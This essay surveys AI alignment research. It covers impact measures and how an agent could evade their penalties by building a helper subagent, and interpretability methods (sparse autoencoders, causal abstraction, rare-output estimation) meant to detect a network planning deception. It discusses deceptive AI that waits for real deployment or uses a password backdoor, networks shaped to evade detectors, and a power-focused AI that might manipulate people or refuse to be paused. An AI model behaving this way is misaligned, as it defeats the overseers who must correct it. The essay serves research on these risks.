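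With the stepwise baseline, the first agent can avoid the penalty by building the second and then doing nothing forever. The penalty compares the actual world with one in which the first agent did nothing at the last step. Since it did do nothing, the two worlds are identical if there is no randomness, and the penalty is zero. The second agent can pursue the goal however it likes, as long as the first can go on doing nothing. Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that this defeats every measure with this baseline, including twenty billion questions.

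A commenter objected that nobody should use the stepwise baseline without rollouts, since it misses all delayed effects, with or without a second agent. With rollouts, the first agent compares two futures, one in which it builds the second agent and then waits, and one in which it only waits. Any effect the second agent would have on the auxiliary rewards then counts against building it.

The reply was that rollouts turn a limit on what the agent can do into a limit on what its creation actually does. In Armstrong's example, AUP keeps the first agent from pressing a red button or gaining the ability to teleport. The second agent must still not press the button, but it may learn to teleport. *Subagents and impact measures* concludes that creating a second agent lets the first become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, though not weaker. This mostly neutralizes AUP, which tries to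 limit power. It does not neutralize relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, or twenty billion questions with the original inaction baseline, because those questions are about the world, regardless of which agent changed it.

An agent is also penalised only once for building a helper, but at every step for doing the work itself. Suppose a job takes 100 ordinary steps with an impact of 0.05 each, or 5 in total, and building a helper has an impact of 2. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, building the helper reduces the total penalty by $3\lambda$, so a larger weight makes it more attractive. A designer can prevent this by raising the weight until no action is worth taking, but then the agent doesn't do the job either.

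Nobody has shown that an agent could build helpers this easily. Armstrong argued more generally that no proof rules out an agent building one without triggering the penalty, so a superintelligent agent could probably find a way in most situations. The commenter thought designers could choose auxiliary rewards that any second agent would affect.

Turner later suggested another repair, using the agent's main goal as the only auxiliary function. If a helper makes the agent better able to achieve that goal, the penalty increases by definition. A critic objected that this version no longer tries to prevent ordinary side effects, and that Turner had tested it only in a small grid world about shutdown. The critic wanted evidence that such an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. As the penalty's weight rises, the agent might instead switch directly from taking over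 the world to doing nothing.

### Whether impact can be independent of values

Rohin Shah raised an objection that applies even when there is only one agent. He argued that an impact measure can hardly be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (loose enough that the AI can still do things people want) all at once.

Any two of these three properties are easy to get together. If the task's reward is at most 1, a penalty of 2 for every action is objective and safe, but the agent will never do anything. A penalty of zero is objective and leaves the agent free to be useful, but it prevents nothing. To have all three properties, a measure would have to separate catastrophes from useful changes without relying on information about what people care about. Shah's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. If people had valued human superiority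 at board games above almost everything else, building AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been the same. Shah said that he had not proved his claim, but he wanted anyone who proposed an impact measure to explain why the claim did not apply to it.

Turner replied that people's actual goals are not like this. He argued that real catastrophes, unlike benign events, destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, so an objective measure could be enough. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact and said he had yet to see one. He also warned against declaring something impossible after a short effort, since researchers had just solved several other problems that had seemed impossible. He did not claim that AUP was already safe for very powerful systems.

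Another participant in the discussion doubted that an AI would cause a disaster by having a large impact when people wanted a small one. People will want AI to help them manage a fast-changing world, and this person expected things to go wrong gradually, as people lost their grip on what was happening. In that case the intended behaviour may have as much impact as the disaster.

By 2021, Krakovna mostly agreed with Shah. She told AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of values, citing Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters only if the water was special, which depends on human preferences. She did not think the problem ruled out impact measures, because designers could give more weight to the options people care about. She suggested that this would have an advantage over learning values in general,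 since people could see which part of the reward was there to limit impact, but she was not very certain of this.

Her solution brings back the problem impact measures were supposed to avoid. Turner once listed independence from values as a requirement because an impact measure is most useful when value learning fails, and a measure based on learned values could fail at the same time. (He later withdrew the list as a way of judging impact measures.) If designers learn the weights from people's choices, they also need to make assumptions about human mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

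The critique's third premise, that the solution fails once someone restores the hard feature, is therefore proven for the plain stepwise baseline. It probably also holds for AUP with rollouts if the agent can easily build a helper. The helper is a weaker objection to relative reachability, where the main support for the premise is Shah's argument, which is persuasive but informal.

### Protecting human power

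Turner himself listed the *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*: a solution probably would not help to align an AI's values, developers under competitive pressure might skip any safeguard that takes time or computing power, and it is unclear how limiting impact leads to a good and stable future. His *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reframes the research on AUP as a way to stop AI systems from gaining power.

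Researchers still use AUP. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces its auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs. Adjusting the weight addresses the difficulty from the vase example, where the right weight depended on the length of the detour. The method comes with a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which is useful for errors that people can observe, count and survive, but not for a catastrophe that happens once and ends the experiment.

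Other recent proposals measure what happens to people's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that research on side effects has typically looked at passive objects that are broken or made unreachable, and studies an assistant that takes power away from a bystander while helping someone else. This brings back an important part of the original danger, people's loss of control over their situation, which has no equivalent for objects such as vases.

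*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and makes human power the goal. It defines power as people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The AI favours actions that increase total human power, but doesn't always choose the one that increases it most. This goal by definition gives the AI a reason not to disempower humanity. But the paper lists possible side effects, including manipulating people's beliefs, shifting power from some people to others, and sometimes refusing to be paused or destroyed.

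*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives the same list a year later. It argues that these effects may not be undesirable, since the AI would cause them only when they increase total human power by its own measure. That is a reasonable defence if the measure is right, but if it is wrong, the AI could refuse to be paused just when people want to correct it.

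## Interpretability theory: formal definitions of understanding a network

Assistance games and impact measures concern the goal an AI pursues. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. In item 25 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky asked the question he most wants answered about a dangerous system: "So was it planning how to kill us or not?"

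Elsewhere in MIRI's list he argues that watching the system's behaviour can't settle this, because an AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead people. He also thinks an answer would not be enough, since finding a murderous plan in one network doesn't show how to build a network without one. Still, reliable evidence of such a plan would be a good reason to switch the system off.

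Theorists have formalized several parts of what it means to understand a network. None of their definitions covers plans or killing, so the important question is how much more work each would need to address item 25.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, one per neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher can't count on finding one neuron that stands for deception and reading its activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy model to show how a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things.

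Their network receives $n$ numbers, called features, squeezes them into a smaller number of dimensions $m$, and tries to recover the originals:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \text{output}=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between output and input. The inputs are sparse, meaning that most features are zero in any given input, much as most concepts are irrelevant to any given sentence.

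The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can store their difference, $h=x_1-x_2$, and output $\text{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. If only the first is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are both correct. If the features are 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong by 0.5. Alternatively, the network can store only the first feature and always output the average value of the second.

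Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, at a strength anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is $p^2/3$ if the features share the dimension and $p/3-p^2/4$ if the network stores only one:

| How often each feature is active | Sharing the dimension | Storing one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Half the time | 0.083 | 0.104 |
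| One time in ten | 0.003 | 0.031 |

Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7, because as $p$ falls, collisions become rare faster than the features do. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of sharing "superposition". In their first experiment, a network had five dimensions for 20 features of decreasing importance. There was no superposition when the features were always active. As the inputs became sparser, features first shared dimensions in opposite pairs, as in the example, and eventually all 20 were in superposition.

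Five features can also share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each one leaks about 31% of its strength into each of its two neighbours, but a negative $b$ can push the leak below zero, where the ReLU removes it.

Researchers still use the toy model because they know what its features are. For example, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a version with 100 features and 20 dimensions to test whether superposition makes networks easier to fool. The test requires measuring superposition exactly, which nobody can do in a real network without knowing its true features.

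The toy model gives a reason to doubt that anyone could find a plan by reading neurons one at a time, but the network contains no plans because it only copies its input.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a real network also packs sparse features into too few dimensions, researchers can try to unpack them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train on the activations $h$ of the first:

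$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $h$, and its entries are called latents. Training rewards the SAE for making $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most latents at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each latent and try to name it.

In 2023 researchers reported that many latents in small language models were easy to interpret, and by 2024 others had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. An early progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models as one of its two main goals. For item 25, the hope was that some latent would mean "I am deceiving these people".

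Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so it was unclear how well SAEs worked. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) judged them on detecting harmful intent in user prompts, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The team fitted classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with new jailbreaks.

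The baseline for the SAEs was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The score was the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. The team had expected them to have an advantage there, because relying on so few concepts should make them less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

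More training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A linear probe that used the reconstruction $\hat h$ in place of $h$ scored 0.048 lower on the new data, and still 0.039 lower after the extra training.

Smith and colleagues therefore made SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in it, but they didn't call SAEs useless. While preparing the data, they had found an SAE latent for question marks that separated the two classes well, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Fixing this flaw probably helped the linear probe too. They could not tell why the SAEs did worse. The SAEs may have failed to capture the concept of harmful intent, or the network may not have a simple concept of it.

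*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at probing and at finding flaws in datasets. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. The same paper still describes SAEs as a popular tool in a field that includes research on misalignment risks.

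The DeepMind result is weaker evidence about item 25 than it seems. The linear probe needed thousands of labelled examples, and nobody has thousands of examples of an AI secretly planning to kill people. Researchers can train small models to deceive and use those, but they then have to hope that an AI with such plans looks similar inside. People hoped an SAE would reveal things nobody had thought to look for because it needs no labels, and a test with good labels doesn't measure that advantage. The probe also detected intent in the user rather than in the network, and a network that recognises harmful requests could still have harmful plans of its own.

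In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and co-authors complain that most studies had judged SAEs by proxy measures, such as how well a language model still predicts text when its activations are replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Any SAE can be scored this way, but a good score is not evidence that it would reveal a model's plan. This fits the streetlight critique well. However, comparing SAEs with a fair competitor on one ordinary task was enough to expose the problem, and the researchers who ran the test had put much of their own work into SAEs.

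### When an algorithm describes a network

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network first detects whether people are watching and then uses the result to determine its behavior. Causal abstraction is a formal account of when such a description is correct. The description should predict what happens when somebody interferes with the network, as well as what the network normally outputs.

A standard example is a puzzle with four shapes. The answer is yes if the left pair and the right pair are alike in the sense that both match or both don't. One algorithm for this computes $L$ (whether the left pair matches), then $R$ (whether the right pair matches), and compares the two. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher can proceed as follows:

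1. Run both on a base input, such as two circles and two stars. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
2. Run both on a source input whose left pair doesn't match.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base value of $L$ with the source value. The answer becomes no.
4. In the network, replace whatever part of the activations is supposed to hold $L$ in the same way, and let the network finish.

The algorithm counts as a correct description if the two answers agree for every base and source, and for swaps of $R$ as well. The share of swaps on which they agree measures partial success.

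Superposition makes the last step harder, since there may be no set of neurons that holds $L$ and nothing else. Researchers therefore transform the activations with an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and transform back:

$$h^{*}=\phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_L,\ \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\bigr)$$

In 2024 Atticus Geiger and others showed that a network trained on the puzzle passes this test when $\phi$ is just a rotation.

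Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task correctly describes any network that solves the task, under conditions they consider reasonable. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that each layer can be set to produce any possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

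Roughly, this works because $\phi$ can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network is doing. If no two inputs share the same activations, $\phi$ can identify the input from its activations, compute $L$, and write the result in the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ only has to return some activations from which the network will produce the required answer.

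This is fatal for item 25 if $\phi$ is unrestricted. For example, one algorithm might answer honestly, while another first checks whether it is being tested and answers honestly if it is. They give the same answers on test inputs, so both count as correct descriptions of the same network. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem in human behaviour, where any reward function can fit a woman who eats cake if the planner is chosen freely. They suggested that looking inside her head might help, but here the network's internals have the same ambiguity.

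Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and a language model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. With a flexible $\phi$, the algorithm agreed with randomly initialized language models on 100% of swaps. On the shape puzzle, agreement with a small untrained network was over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. These networks could not do the tasks, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions.

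The theorem guarantees that a map $\phi$ exists, but not that anyone can find it. In the experiments, the learned $\phi$ failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Another algorithm for the shape puzzle stayed at about 50% even with a flexible $\phi$, probably because $\phi$ was still not flexible enough.

Explanations can be ambiguous even in networks small enough to check completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal test for matching a network, and one algorithm could match several places in it.

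### Restricting the map

The obvious repair is to limit $\phi$. With linear maps, agreement in the language task rose roughly in step with what the model had learned, and was nearly perfect only after full training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but had no principled justification for the restriction. Linear maps will miss any information stored non-linearly, but more complex maps may lead researchers to find algorithms that the network doesn't implement.

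Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but keep the definition. They think a network does implement all those algorithms, but only in the sense that someone with the right map could use them to control it. Philosophers had already met this problem, because under a loose definition of computing, even a rock runs every simple program. For Geiger, Harding and Icard, a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new situations.

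They illustrate this with a child who solves the puzzle when it is made of shapes and faces. If the child is comparing the two pairs, the same method should work with arrows pointing up and down. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong or too broad. A map contrived to fit old examples gives no reason to expect success with arrows, but a description in the network's own terms might. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task.

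Others restrict the map further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, requires linear maps of bounded size. But linear maps can also introduce features that the network lacks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show this with a grammatical rule that no English speaker follows, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

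Suppose a network stores gender as −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but nothing later in the network uses this number. Another number decides the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above it. Both subjects are singular, so for both this number is −0.5. The man's activations are $(-1,-0.5)$ and the woman's are $(1,-0.5)$. Now a map picks out the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes, and a researcher swaps the part of the activations that lies along it. The two differ by $(2,0)$, and the part of this difference along the diagonal is $(1,1)$. The man's activations become

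$$(-1,-0.5)+(1,1)=(0,\ 0.5)$$

and the network outputs "are". It looks as if gender controls the verb, although the connection exists only in the map.

The same thing can happen with a plausible feature. In the sum 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so a person carries a ten. Researchers used a linear map to find what looked like this carry in Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open language model, and swapping it changed the answers by ten, as expected if the model carries. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. This suggests that the model can add about as well without the feature, though it doesn't quite prove that the model ignores it, because networks can compensate for deleted parts.

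The successful swaps used examples that were held out from the map's training, so testing on ordinary held-out examples doesn't protect against this mistake. Deleting the feature is a useful extra check, and testing new kinds of input may be another. For a suspected plan to deceive, though, the most informative new input would be a real opportunity to take over, which nobody wants to test.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

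Testers can also miss a dangerous behaviour because it is rare. If a chatbot gives a catastrophic reply once in 100 million replies, somebody who reads a million has a 99% chance of seeing none. At a billion replies a day, the chatbot would give about ten catastrophic ones. ARC formalized this problem as low-probability estimation.

In the definition from ARC's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), there is a model $M$, a distribution $\mathcal D$ over its inputs, and a property $C$ that is 1 for the outputs of interest and 0 for all others. The task is to estimate

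$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[C(M(x))=1\bigr]$$

efficiently, even when the probability is tiny. Sampling $n$ inputs works only if the probability is larger than about $1/n$. Below that, the sample almost always contains no such output, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

ARC studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token, a word or piece of a word, as its next output. The token was harmless, but a computer can check for it instantly.

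ARC compared two approaches. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the event likely, draws from those more often, and then corrects for having done so. If the search makes the event ten million times more common, an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up once in 100 draws. Counting each occurrence as a ten-millionth gives the right answer again:

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{10^{7}}=10^{-9}$$

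Activation extrapolation estimates an event's probability without needing an input that triggers it. Researchers record the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of the distribution lies in the region where the event would happen. Suppose the target token's score is on average 12 points below what it needs to be, with a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the event is six standard deviations away and has a probability of about $10^{-9}$. A small error in the fit can cause a large error in this estimate. If the correct standard deviation is 2.2, the probability is about 25 times higher.

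In ARC's tests, importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates. But importance sampling may miss some deceptive behavior, because it relies on finding inputs that trigger the behavior. If a network misbehaves only when given a particular password of 20 random letters, and a nearly correct password has no effect, searching for that password may be no better than guessing. Extrapolation could in principle detect the network's machinery for checking a password without the password itself, though a bell curve fitted to ordinary inputs would not.

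*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this research for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. It adds a scoring rule for such small numbers, because on many ordinary scales an estimate of $10^{-9}$ for an event with a probability of $10^{-5}$ looks almost perfect despite being 10,000 times too low. It also adds a method that splits the rare event into stages. If one prompt in ten gets the target token's score past a first level, one in ten of those gets it past a second, and so on through eight levels, the whole event has a probability of $0.1^8=10^{-8}$, but no stage is hard to sample.

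Contestants in ARC's 2026 contest estimate the average output of a random network. This is similar to estimating the probability of a rare event, since a probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The contest task doesn't involve rare events, however.

The formal problem keeps more of the original danger than the toy model of superposition does, but its symbols $C$ and $\mathcal D$ still hide difficulties. $C$ is easy to compute if it means "the output is this token", but nobody can compute it if it means "the output is part of a plan to kill people". In the second case, the symbol stands in for an unsolved problem, like $R(a)$ in Yudkowsky's example of the anvil. The estimate also covers only inputs that $\mathcal D$ can produce. A deceptive AI might wait for evidence that it has really been deployed, such as news that nobody could have faked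 during testing. If $\mathcal D$ gives that input a probability of zero, even a perfect estimate leaves it out.

### Networks that resist interpretation

Each formalization would help with a different part of item 25. SAEs could help find a plan that nobody had thought to look for. Causal abstraction could help check whether the network actually uses the plan, and low-probability estimation could show how often the network would act on it. SAEs have had by far the most practical use, although the toy model behind them has the least to do with danger. ARC started from the danger and so far has results only for small models and harmless tokens.

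Methods based on any of the three could fail on a network that works against being understood. Yudkowsky argues that training a network against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. This can happen without any scheming. Suppose developers train 1,000 networks, of which 900 are harmless, 90 have dangerous plans that the detector can identify, and ten have dangerous plans that it can't. If the developers discard every network that the detector flags, the share of dangerous networks falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but all the dangerous networks that remain pass the test. If the developers continue training and selecting networks with the detector, they may get more networks with dangerous plans that it can't identify.

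The network in the toy model of superposition is trained only to copy its input, so hiding a feature would not improve its performance. The same has mostly been true of real language models, which makes SAEs and linear maps more reasonable tools for them than for a network that training has pushed to avoid detection. Such a network might store its plans non-linearly, and linear maps would miss them. Researchers who switched to unrestricted maps could find whatever algorithm they were looking for, even if the network didn't use it.

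ARC's definition covers hostile networks, because $M$ can be any model. But ARC's tests used ordinary transformers, and an estimator that works on those may fail on a network with a hidden password. ARC's backdoor game addresses this case more directly, since its attacker knows the defender's method before choosing the function, though in item 25 the attacker may be the network itself.

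## Whether the hard part is known and whether ease decides what gets studied

A critic who says that a theorem leaves out the hard part of a danger has to know what the hard part is. Soares thought it was the sharp left turn, the point at which he expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations while its good behaviour does not. He judged a dozen or so research plans by whether they dealt with it. Several of the people he had criticized replied in the comments, and much of what they wrote was about whether he had identified the hard part correctly.

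### Concrete difficulties and vague ones

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, recommended that researchers look for the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and try to solve them. He advised against becoming too pessimistic about an approach before seeing where it gets stuck. He thought Soares was relying on an intuition that had not yet been tested much against reality or formal reasoning and was probably too imprecise to guide anyone's choice of research.

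Soares had objected that an AI might gain abilities from a source other than training, as humans did from culture, and that ARC's system for reporting what an AI knows would then fall behind. Christiano replied that he often thinks about such sources and listed four. An AI might run its own internal search for strategies that work. Patterns of thought that happen to gain influence inside it might crowd out others. The AI might work out how to think better, or it might start using new algorithms that bring their own dangers. ARC writes down cases like these, asks whether a proposed safety method would still work, and adds any failure to its list of problems. Christiano considered some of the problems real but none fatal.

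Christiano also drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with evolution. He argued that humans stopped behaving in ways that spread their DNA because they had never cared about spreading it. If they had, they would have tried to build a culture that helped them do it. Similarly, an AI whose goals are right before it begins to change its own thinking would try to keep them right. Christiano admits that it might fail, and the argument doesn't apply to an AI that starts out with the wrong goals.

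The dangerous ways of thinking may be the ones no human understands, which nobody can write down in advance. Christiano thought researchers could still test whether a safety method handles them. They could take a fact about reasoning that people learned only from experience, pretend nobody ever learned it, and check whether the method still works on an AI that relies on it.

John Wentworth, who published his own version of the critique two years later, answered that Christiano was assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem is not itself the hard part. If it is, people who work only on what they can already state will miss it. In his experience, anyone who examines many plans soon starts running into bottlenecks that feel alike. He argued that researchers should try to find out what these bottlenecks have in common, and that they can mostly ignore plans that don't address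 them, even before anyone has defined them precisely. He compared Christiano's caution to claiming not to know whether an updated covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is over.

Christiano replied that a difficulty is concrete if someone can give examples of it and show how it defeats particular plans, even if it has not been formalized. He would have accepted the sharp left turn as the name of a pattern if researchers had seen plausible plans fail in this way. But he knew of no plan that had survived the ordinary objections and then failed like this. Existing plans failed for much more basic reasons. He suspected that the vagueness of Soares's argument hid fatal flaws.

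By this point the two disagreed less than they seemed to, since both wanted to study how plans fail and generalize from that. ARC's backdoor game gives Wentworth some support, because the hard part there was stating the problem faithfully. ARC could describe the worry about deception in words but couldn't formalize it faithfully, so it settled for a random trigger. However, Wentworth's advice includes no rule for when to stop. Another commenter pointed out that someone who follows it could spend any amount of time looking for a faithful statement of a difficulty that doesn't exist.

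### Researchers who expect something else

Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he considered did little about a sharp left turn, but he thought such a turn was unlikely and saw his job as solving the problem in the futures he expected. He cared a lot about whether he was wrong, but found it hard to understand why Soares and Yudkowsky were so sure. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% probability and considered many other possibilities plausible.

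Other commenters tried to explain the disagreement. One thought it came from the belief that developers will at some point stop teaching AI systems through training, and that the systems will instead learn over something like a lifetime. Another rejected evolution as the precedent, arguing that it shaped how humans learn and what their brains find rewarding but did not directly train anybody's goals. This commenter thought the better comparison was between how a child learns and what the adult ends up valuing. A researcher from the reporting project said Soares had misread the project, which was supposed to help people specify what to reward. The researcher regarded a sharp left turn as roughly the separate problem of whether the AI adopts the intended goal at all.

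Suppose Ngo's 20% estimate is correct, and a safety method works in every future except those with a sharp left turn. The method then has an 80% chance of being enough, so it is very reasonable for one theorist to work on it. But if everyone makes the same choice, the field has nothing prepared for the other 20%. Critics therefore don't need to be sure that the danger has a certain hard feature to fault a whole field for ignoring it, although this is a much weaker objection to a single paper.

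Ngo returned to the dispute in *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of alignment research at AI companies. He judged that events had vindicated Christiano's prediction of a much slower takeoff, or rise to superhuman ability, than Yudkowsky had originally expected. A slower takeoff makes it more reasonable to assume that a safety method can keep pace with an AI's growth. It does not rule out Soares's scenario, because abilities could grow slowly and still carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does. Ngo also did not conclude that Christiano had found the hard part. He broadly agrees with Yudkowsky's criticism of iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to combine many human-imitating systems into a more capable one. On this view, each system may be safe, but the difficulty is hidden in how they interact.

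### The cost of being wrong about the hard part

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* that much of what it calls streetlighting is an efficient way to set priorities. Theorists very often disagree about what the hard parts are. The lists of core problems that Wentworth relied on were all different, and Christiano had once listed 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Kwa inferred that most people's views of the problem are wrong.

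A danger can have several hard parts, so two lists of them with nothing in common could both be correct. But because theorists disagree, they can't confirm a list by asking one another. Someone who sticks to the wrong list may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter, or on an approach that cannot work. Kwa guessed that this kind of persistence had historically done as much damage to the field as streetlighting. His examples were the leading research programmes of 2018, many of which had not progressed much, and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He thought decision theory had once taken about 30% of researchers' time, and asked readers to correct the figure if it was wrong.

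Kwa suspected that MIRI's interest in decision theory was itself partly streetlighting. As he understood it, MIRI's leaders believed around 2012 that AI would go well only if people solved several problems, and they did a lot of decision theory because that was the problem they could best hire researchers for. Kwa was not certain of this, but if he is right, MIRI, which produced two of the three best-known versions of the critique, once chose its own topic partly based on which researchers it could hire.

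A later online discussion offers Kwa some support. A commenter who had lectured in Tokyo on mathematical theories of agency recalled telling the audience that most of this research was still about the idealized agents of 2014, and asking why so few people had applied it to language models. Another participant defended the theorists, writing that failing at problems that might help is a lot better than solving problems that almost certainly won't.

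Which of them is right depends on two probabilities, that researchers solve a problem and that the solution matters. These numbers are invented:

| Problem | Chance of solving it | Chance that it matters | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, by its supporters' estimate | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Hard, by a more cautious estimate | 5% | 20% | 1% |

A theorist who is 60% sure of having found the hard part should work on it, even though failure is very likely. If the extent of disagreement among informed people ought to lower that confidence to 20%, the theorist should work on the easy problem instead, even though the difficulty of both problems is unchanged. Whether a theorist is streetlighting can therefore depend on how much confidence anyone is entitled to have about what matters.

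Kwa added that people cannot yet work on many "core hard problems". For example, "Nobody knows what is going on inside these enormous matrices" describes a lack of knowledge, not a task such as "Change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data". In his view, progress consists of methods that solve such tasks and would also be useful in a plan for very capable AI. Somebody still has to turn the lack of knowledge into tasks, and Wentworth thinks researchers neglect this step.

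Some researchers think the disagreement is exaggerated. One wrote that several people partly agree on a set of obstacles that will defeat any plan that ignores them, and that most of the field doesn't understand these obstacles. The researcher based this on conversations with many alignment researchers and on the research they had chosen, and replied "I don't believe you" when somebody said that people in the criticized areas understood the problem very well.

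### Alice and Bob

The critique's remaining premise is that researchers choose a formalization because they can solve it. Wentworth offers two explanations for this, and the first does not assume that anyone has bad reasons.

Alice and Bob have just finished their computer science degrees, and each gets a few months of support to try alignment research. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether it helps humanity survive.

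Wentworth gives no figures, but an example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, a researcher on a hard problem has a 40% chance of renewed support, and one on an easy problem has an 80% chance. After three years the numbers left are

$$50\times0.4^3=3.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad50\times0.8^3=25.6$$

so nearly nine in ten of those who remain work on easy problems. The value of the problems appears nowhere in the calculation. The result would be the same if the hard problems were all that mattered or if they were a complete waste of time, and Wentworth says himself that under this model the easy problems could be the right ones.

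New recruits reduce the effect. If 50 people join each side every year, the numbers eventually settle at about 83 and 250, a ratio of one to three.

Wentworth thinks AI companies select among theories in a similar way. In his lightly fictionalized story, a chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. He consults Eliezer, whose theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety, and Paul, whose theory might, on a generous reading, sometimes permit it. Sam's company adopts Paul's theory and over time replaces it with a version even more compatible with racing. The company chooses Paul's theory because it is convenient, though it may be no easier to work on than Eliezer's.

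### Carol

Newcomers also seem to drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. Wentworth's second explanation is that they flinch from hard ones. In his example, Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge, and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the problem, so nobody could correct it through training or by trying again. She wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, but sees nowhere to begin and within seconds turns back to something easier.

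In Wentworth's account, the researcher justifies working on the easier version of the problem after she has chosen it. She may say that it is useful progress, or that her work is for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the hard problem. Most often she gives no reason, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

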